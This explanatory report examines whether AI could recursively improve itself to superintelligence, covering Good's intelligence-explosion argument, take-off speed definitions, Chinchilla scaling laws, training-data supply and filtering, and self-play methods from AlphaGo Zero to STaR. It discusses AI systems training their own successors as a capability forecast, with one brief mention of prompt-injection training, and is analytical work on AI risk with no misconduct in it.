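# Could AI Improve Itself to Superintelligence? The Evidence for Sudden and Gradual Take-off

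## What is the claim, and which steps does it rest on?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. In a common account, a company trains an AI model on enough good data and the model learns to improve itself. Each improvement helps it find the next, and before long it is superintelligent and solves problems that people have failed to solve for generations, such as curing cancer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gave a popular version in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. In this version, a company with an AI that outperforms its best researchers could run many copies around the clock to work on AI itself, and progress could become very fast. Hastings-Woodhouse lists curing diseases first among the possible benefits.

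Many people in the field take the idea seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of the machine-learning researchers who responded gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion, meaning a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a 60% or greater chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. A month later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Clark expects the speed-up to be especially promising for science and medicine.

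### Good's argument and its hidden premises

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

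Many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", as Yudkowsky (2013) remarked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, and doesn't explain how to build one. Good thought this would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought; the idea that more data would be enough came later. The argument also doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. If the thesis is false, a machine that is 10% better than its predecessor might design a successor that is only 5% better, which then designs one that is 2.5% better, and so on. The machines would keep improving,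 but would level off at little more than 20% above the starting point.

Time is missing too. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that a sudden take-off is likely, illustrates why it matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. It dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because its growth depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the promptly released neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI take-off likewise depends on both how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long a round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026)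 treats the length of a round as a neglected quantity that can determine the whole course of events.

Yudkowsky described three possible levels of return on reinvestment. Returns may shrink quickly, because many computing problems need exponentially more calculation for each equal step in performance, and the result would be a "fizzle". They may stay near the level that has kept the world economy growing, in which case AI would speed up growth gradually. Or they may be far higher. He takes this last case seriously because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains directly into more hardware and better algorithms.

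According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Yudkowsky also popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In a December 2008 post, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", with almost nothing in between. The phrase has since acquired several meanings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work. In the broad sense, which is more useful, recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, whether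 or not humans take part. This has already begun, but that does not show whether an explosion will follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation would not guarantee one, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

### How developers make a current model

Today's leading models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Training searches for good values of these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives an enormous amount of text, cut into short pieces (tokens), and predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts all the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning all help with prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each.

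Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts each task, often many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can easily check the answer, such as writing a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A rule of thumb for pretraining is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a network of 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers can get a better model by using more training compute or by raising algorithmic efficiency, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced by a factor of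 700 the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model.

"Improves itself" is a loose description, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Today, an AI system can do the work of an AI researcher. It writes training code, runs experiments, and produces or grades training data, and a later model benefits. Older writing often meant something more direct. *Recursive self-improvement*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes "seed AI", software built to improve itself, and predicts that this will be harder for neural networks. Improvement through AI research is slower than a program editing its own code, because experiments and training runs take time and chips. But it needs no special design, since any model that becomes good enough at AI research can contribute.

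### Five steps that can each fail

Put in terms of current methods, the everyday claim needs the following to hold.

1. *Data yields research ability.* A model that has learned from human text and from graded tasks must become good at AI research, including the choice of which experiments are worth running. It might turn out to be a superb executor with poor judgement. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps persist when it has to choose the goals.

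2. *A model can improve without new human data.* The stock of good human writing is finite and contains mostly what people already know. Past that point a model has to learn from synthetic data, which models produce, or from its own attempts at tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the game of Go, where DeepMind's software became superhuman within days by playing against itself. Go has rules that say who won. A research plan may have no such verdict for years.

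3. *The improvements compound.* Each gain must speed up the search for further gains by more than the loss of the easy discoveries slows it down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the contest as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6* reproduces: the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. AI researchers raise the top of the fraction, and the using-up of easy ideas raises the bottom. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues note, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

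4. *No scarce input stops them.* AI research uses human labour, data, chips for training, chips on which to run the AI researchers, and experimental compute, the calculation that goes into testing ideas. If one of these cannot grow and the others cannot stand in for it, the loop slows to the pace of the scarce one. Hastings-Woodhouse's answer is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, which is true as far as it goes; the open point is how many experiments it takes to find them.

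5. *Ability turns into results in the world.* Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow kind could race ahead alone. Even a broadly superhuman AI would need cells, animals, patients and factories to turn an idea about cancer into a treatment.

The steps are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities (five steps at 80% each would give 33%) does not give a reliable probability for the whole claim. An AI with real research judgement (step 1), for example, would also be better at getting round a shortage of data or designing experiments that need fewer resources. A step can also hold only in part. Anthropic argues that AI without good judgement would still produce compounding acceleration, since each human researcher could then direct far more work. Superintelligence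 would also remain possible if step 3 or 4 failed, because progress could continue, without the runaway speed, for as long as companies kept adding chips and staff.

### Speed, smoothness and starting date

Take-off is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. A sudden take-off lasts months or less, and a gradual one lasts years or more. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used different categories. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, his fast take-off takes minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. Much of what people now call fast would be moderate by his definition. He also set a higher end point, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes as an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. The "explosion" in the 2023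 survey could take nearly five years, so it might well be gradual.

Whether a take-off is continuous is a separate question from how fast it is. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls a take-off continuous if AI develops roughly as one would have expected from extrapolating past progress. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a continuous rise can still be very steep. It discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI at most a year later. That forecast contains no jump. Conversely, one breakthrough could produce a jump that is followed by years of slow work.

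Calling a take-off slow or fast also doesn't specify when it will start. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that people hear "slow" and think "far off". Raemon weakly expects that a smooth take-off, in which early, mediocre AI already helps with AI research, would reach superintelligence sooner than one in which AI contributes nothing until late.

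The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This test avoids having to judge when an AI counts as "human-level". Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow take-off would bring economic change without modern precedent. However, AI could improve steadily for years while it remains a small part of the economy, and then suddenly dominate output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows how such a take-off would not count as slow under the test, although the technology advanced gradually. And if output never doubles within a year, the test does not establish how fast AI itself advanced.

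### Measuring ability, and where AI stands in December 2026

Two measures of AI progress recur in the debate. One is the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model's horizon in programming may not carry over to other fields, such as medicine.

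The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. It uses the statistics that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the units are a convention, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Ten points are therefore not a fixed quantity of intelligence, and a straight line on the index does not by itself prove that underlying ability grows at a steady rate.

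Models have improved quickly by either measure. In March 2024, by Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks, and METR then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Leading models now work as agents that write and run code for hours and delegate parts of a job to other agents. As of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. People still set most of the research directions. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI into AI research was growing stronger but was not yet enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even when staff, chips and other outside inputs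 stop growing.

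## How far does more and better training data take a model?

The first of the five steps is that training data gives a model the ability to do research. As a developer adds data and computing power, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth, surprisingly predictable curve. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to this curve. Predicting what the model will be able to do at each point on the curve is much harder.

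### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text, so lower is better. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can't be predicted with certainty. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The constants *A* and *B*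 set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants (*E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.3392, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.2849), the size term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, for a loss of 1.921. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−0.2849, or 0.82, which lowers the loss by 0.0255. Doubling it again lowers the loss by only 0.021. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.6% to 15.0% and then to 15.3%.

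These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which matters when *D* runs to hundreds of billions. Their own fit has *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With it, extra data helps Chinchilla even less:

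| Training tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.895 | 1.957 |
| 5.6 trillion | 1.874 | 1.944 |

Halving the data term takes about 11 times as much data with the original constants and nearly 7 times as much with the new ones. Even unlimited data would lower the loss of this 70-billion-weight model by only 0.14 or 0.08, respectively, so a developer who adds data also needs a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Earlier advice was to use ten times as much compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range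 of tests.

The re-estimated formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which still prints the original constants, stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Developers often use far more tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

The formula has no threshold beyond which improvement speeds up. It is also only a curve fitted to past models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on larger training runs than those used for the fit, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Nobody can use it to predict what loss a superintelligence would have or when one would arrive.

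### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens requires no difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on noticing an error in a proof, and that a model learns to do this, raising the probability it assigns to those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by about 0.0002, around a hundredth of the reduction from doubling the data once. An ability that is very important for research could therefore appear without visibly changing the loss curve.

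Many tasks also require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in three attempts out of five. On some of the benchmarks in the ECI, Epoch AI's fitted curves are so steep that a small general improvement takes a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it.

Progress is more regular when measured across many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The four models in each generation shared their methods and data but differed in training compute, and capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the slope at about 6.5 ECI points each time compute grows by a factor of *e*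 (2.72), which is 4.5 points per doubling or 15 per tenfold increase. At this rate, the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take 22 times as much compute with unchanged methods.

Each equal step on the ECI requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Scaling alone therefore gives steady progress only while compute keeps growing exponentially, and a sudden take-off would need something else, such as much faster progress in algorithms. The slope is uncertain, since the newest Llama generation gave an estimate 40% lower than the one before it. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee competence at a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

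### What makes data good

There is no accepted measure of data quality. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses a practical definition, by which one dataset is better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better.

Most raw training data comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Much of it is navigation menus, advertising, spam and copies of other pages. Developers first extract the readable text, then use simple rules to remove pages that are in unwanted languages or too repetitive. Next, they remove copies and near-copies (deduplication), so that the model trains on more varied text and memorises less. Finally, they use a small model to score the remaining pages and keep those with the highest scores.

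*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each stage helps by changing only the data and keeping the model and training method fixed. In a model of 1.4 billion weights, filtering with rules and removing duplicates gave a score of 27.5 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Using a classifier to keep only the best pages raised this to 30.2. In larger models, a classifier that looked for text resembling Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, while one that looked for answers to questions, including popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply, led to 41.0. Human judgements of quality helped little in choosing pages.

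A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the resulting dataset and some added code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. If the same saving carried over to the largest models, it would raise their ECI scores by about 12 points, based on the slope above. That gain is substantial, but a developer can't get it from the same web pages every year.

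A stricter form of selection keeps only textbook-style pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one dataset built this way, *FineWeb-Edu*. A Llama model graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on those grades picked out the educational pages from the whole collection. A model trained on these pages needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on a rival dataset.

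*Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens from each of three versions of the same web data and tested them on hard school science questions. The model trained on FineWeb without the additional quality filter got 25.2% right, about what guessing gives with four options. The model trained on data selected by the educational filter got 34.6%, and the one using a newer filter got 35.7%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens and also found that filtered data beat a random sample on eight common tasks.

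All these comparisons give each model a limited budget, and the advantage of filtering depends on that limit. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of increasing size on all six datasets for increasing lengths of time. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best once models had at least 330 million weights and made enough passes over the data. A large model can apparently learn what is useful in poor pages without letting the rest interfere. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered data will give better results than one standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. Until training reaches that scale, which by their figures is some 2,000 times that of the largest current pretraining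 runs, filtering is mainly a way to save compute.

### Demonstrations and training environments

Web pages mostly contain finished work, with few of the false starts and decisions behind it. To teach a model how to do a job, AI companies pay experts to write demonstrations of tasks, and the model learns to predict the experts' steps. They also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and an automatic grader. One example is a copy of a company's software with a fault in it and tests that pass once the fault is fixed. Unlike a demonstration, an environment can reward a solution that its designer never thought of.

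The online AI publication Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI companies' spending on outside data grew to billions of dollars a year within two years. They spend far more on compute. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch's estimate. But part of that compute, about 20% by some guesses, goes into making data. Reliable figures are scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues list companies' spending on data among the things they would most like to know.

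Spending more money does not remove every limit on training data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that expertise is the bottleneck. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks, and few of them are available to hire. He expects a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

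### How much human text is left?

Villalobos and colleagues, in the 2024 revision of their study, estimated that the public web indexed by search engines holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10% to 40% of the text left after deduplication is good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much data. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets then held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match the stock in a little over four years. Allowing for uncertainty, the study forecast that this would happen between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if developers used more tokens per weight.

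The forecast period has begun, and there is no sign that developers have used up the stock. Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 20 tokens per weight, such a run uses roughly 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock. At the 600 tokens per weight that they take from DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model, the same compute would use over 200 trillion. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't tell where in this range their runs fall. At 20 tokens per weight, the stock would last until runs use a hundred times as much compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

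Developers have several ways to stretch the supply. If large models can learn from low-quality pages, as the filtering experiments suggest, more of the web is usable. Closed social networks and private messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, together about four times the central estimate for the indexed web. But Villalobos and colleagues consider using this text a grave breach of privacy, doubt its quality and expect it would make the supply last only about a year and a half longer. Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Synthetic data is a more promising substitute.

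Running out of fresh public text would therefore remove one source of steady improvement without stopping progress. A more important problem is that most of the remaining text resembles what models have already trained on. Another hundred trillion tokens of web pages may contain very little about how to choose a promising experiment.

### Would scarce expertise slow the race?

Transformer reports that Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases his case against a sudden take-off mainly on how slowly companies could collect the necessary training data. AI research needs many skills that people learn by experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has yet run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC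 wore a camera and talked through the job, Reed expects that gathering enough material would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that engineers would then need more time to learn how to use such data. He thinks such delays could stretch the take-off by several years.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. Learning from the real world can also be slow. Progress on self-driving cars took decades, even though developers had fast computers and good simulators, because cars can learn on real roads only as fast as safety allows.

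Tom Davidson, whose take-off model appeared earlier, replies that AI could learn to need much less data. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so efficient learning is possible. An AI that had automated AI research might find a comparably efficient learning method within months, practise it on checkable tasks and then need only a few human examples in each new field. Davidson also expects companies to buy whatever data they lack. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most past progress in algorithms was "data-augmenting", meaning that it got more out of the same data. In the Chinchilla formula, an algorithm that learns twice as much from each token has the same effect as doubling *D*.

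Three things weaken this reply. First, the teenager starts with a brain shaped by evolution and sixteen years of experience of moving objects and other people's behaviour, so much of the learning happened before the 20 hours began. Second, the evidence that algorithms are improving comes largely from predicting text, which is plentiful. A tenfold gain in efficiency makes ten examples worth a hundred, but it adds nothing where there are no examples. Third, inventing a new learning method takes research judgement, the skill in shortest supply, and Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at inventing one.

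Reed's argument also has a gap. Much of AI research gives feedback within hours or days, because researchers can test whether a new training method lowers the loss of a small model. An AI can gain some experience of its own there, without recordings of people at work. Scarce expertise is thus a stronger reason to expect delay in chip factories, companies and hospitals than in writing and testing algorithms. AI could therefore become superhuman at optimising software well before it is superhuman at most other work. The length of the delay depends on a learning method that nobody has yet found. The two camps disagree mainly about whether the world would be transformed within months of automated research or within five years, 20 years or longer.

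### Can a model exceed the people it learned from?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Given the opening of a medical text from 1800, a perfect predictor would recommend bloodletting. In the Chinchilla formula, *E* is the loss of a predictor that reproduces the statistics of human text exactly, and no amount of data takes a model below it. One might therefore expect more data to bring a model closer to human writing and then stop helping, which would make human ability its ceiling.

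However, "human" here means all authors together. A person who read for eight hours a day for 60 years would read about 3 billion tokens. Llama 3, a 2024 model, was trained on 15 trillion, about 4,500 times as many. A model with ordinary human skill in every field could connect results that no single specialist has read.

A model can also be more reliable than its sources. When many authors make different mistakes but agree on the right answer, that answer is the most probable one, and a model that gives it will be right more often than a typical author. Mohri and colleagues found a similar effect when they took a sample of normal web pages and added twice as much text from other pages, with the words in random order. A sufficiently large model trained for long enough on this mixture predicted normal text better than one trained on the normal pages alone, because even a scrambled page shows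 which words belong together.

Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it. An author reporting the result of a year-long experiment only has to copy it down, but a model has to know or work out the likely result to predict the sentence well. Training therefore keeps rewarding gains in ability beyond the author's own level, although it doesn't guarantee them.

The argument for a ceiling is stronger when everyone makes the same error. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if that claim appears often enough in its training data. A model trained only on text also cannot learn facts that no text contains or implies. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably need to learn from the real world, through sensors or experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it.

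Reinforcement learning partly overcomes the limits of imitating people, because a grader can reward an answer that no human has given, as happened in Go. In developers' own tests, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, language models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. These results show that models trained largely on human work can outperform skilled people at some of it, but the models also learned from graded tasks, so it remains unclear how far imitation alone would go.

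The remaining limit may be mild for AI research, since a model can get many of the missing facts by running experiments on a computer. In cancer research, many of the missing facts are about cells and patients, and someone has to measure them before a model can use them.

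## Can a model improve itself without new human data?

Step 2 of the claim requires a model to keep improving after it has learned what it can from human writing. Programs that play board games have done this most clearly. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves in Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

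### Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The network's weights start at random values, so its first guesses are worthless. Training then repeats four steps.

1. *Search.* Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, moves the network considers likely, and moves it has rarely tried. The moves it explores most often receive the highest probabilities, and these are usually much better than the network's first guess.
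2. *Play.* The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. *Train.* The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
4. *Repeat.* The improved network guides the next searches, which therefore find still better moves.

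Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training lowers the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The network's forecast of *z* is *v*. For each move, *p* is the network's probability and π is the probability from the search. The sum runs over all moves.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A version with a larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. Master had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

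The gain in each round comes from the search, because training teaches the network to predict what the search will find. The final program scored 5,185 with search, but its network alone scored only 3,055, on a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. A second network, trained on expert human games, was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

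*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that applied nearly the same method to other games. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the champion program for shogi (Japanese chess) in under two. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the rest. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games in parallel. AlphaZero also needed a separate network for each type of game, trained from random weights, so nothing it learned about chess helped it at Go.

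Board games suit self-play unusually well. The rules give an exact simulator that takes very little computation to run, and every game ends with a clear result. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the difficulty is always about right. The rules also imply which moves are best, so the program only has to calculate them. Mathematics and much of programming are similar in this respect, since axioms imply theorems and a computer can run any program. In medicine, someone has to measure the missing facts.

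### The same loop in language models

A language model can learn from its own answers if there is a way to tell which are good. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential version of this in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". People supply a few examples of written-out reasoning and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question, and the program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the answer and asks for reasoning that would lead to it. The model then trains on everything the program has kept, and the process repeats. This method needs an answer key but very little human reasoning. One weakness is that bad reasoning can survive by luck, since a blind guess on a question with five options is right one time in five.

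Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks also uses failed attempts, by making them less likely. The checker can be a set of program tests or a proof checker instead of a list of answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way without human-written solutions. In January 2025 it reported that the model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 71.0%.

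Such training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 72% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 128 attempts, which gives the training program something to reinforce. Somebody therefore has to supply problems of the right difficulty, and harder ones as the model improves.

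*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), has the model invent problems as well as solve them. The problems are small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will output or finding an input that leads to a given output. Running the program checks the answer. The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and for inventing ones that it solves only occasionally. This comes close to self-play in Go, and it raised two models' average scores on mathematics tests by more than ten percentage points, although all the practice was in programming. But both models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and the puzzles were limited to the narrow domain of programs that a computer can run.

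### The gap between judging and producing

Without an answer key or a test, a model has to judge its own work. It can then improve only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of its new training data is right, up from 40%. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the share would stay at 40% and training on them would not improve the model.

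In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap. They had models from several families generate 128 answers to each question and judge each answer once, then compared the accuracy of the answers each model kept with the accuracy of all its answers. On school mathematics, larger models had a positive gap, but the smallest generally did not, even though they got some of the questions right. Under some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement also grew with pretraining compute.

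Results varied greatly between tasks, as these figures for three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen-2 show. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Weights | Trivia answers right | Trivia gap | Sudoku answers right | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

In trivia, a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but only the largest model could use this. The answers it accepted were nearly three times as likely to be correct as its answers overall. A check that is easy in principle therefore helps only if the model can carry it out.

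Improvement also stopped quickly. In the worked example, a judge that kept making errors at the same rates would raise the share of right answers from 57% to 73% in the next round and 84% in the one after. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't keep improving for any longer. One likely reason is that a judge's errors aren't random. The wrong answers that survive are the ones the model tends to rate as correct, and training makes them more common. Given many attempts at each question, the trained model found correct answers to fewer questions than the original model had. Training had made its answers more consistent, but it no longer produced some of the correct answers that had been rare before.

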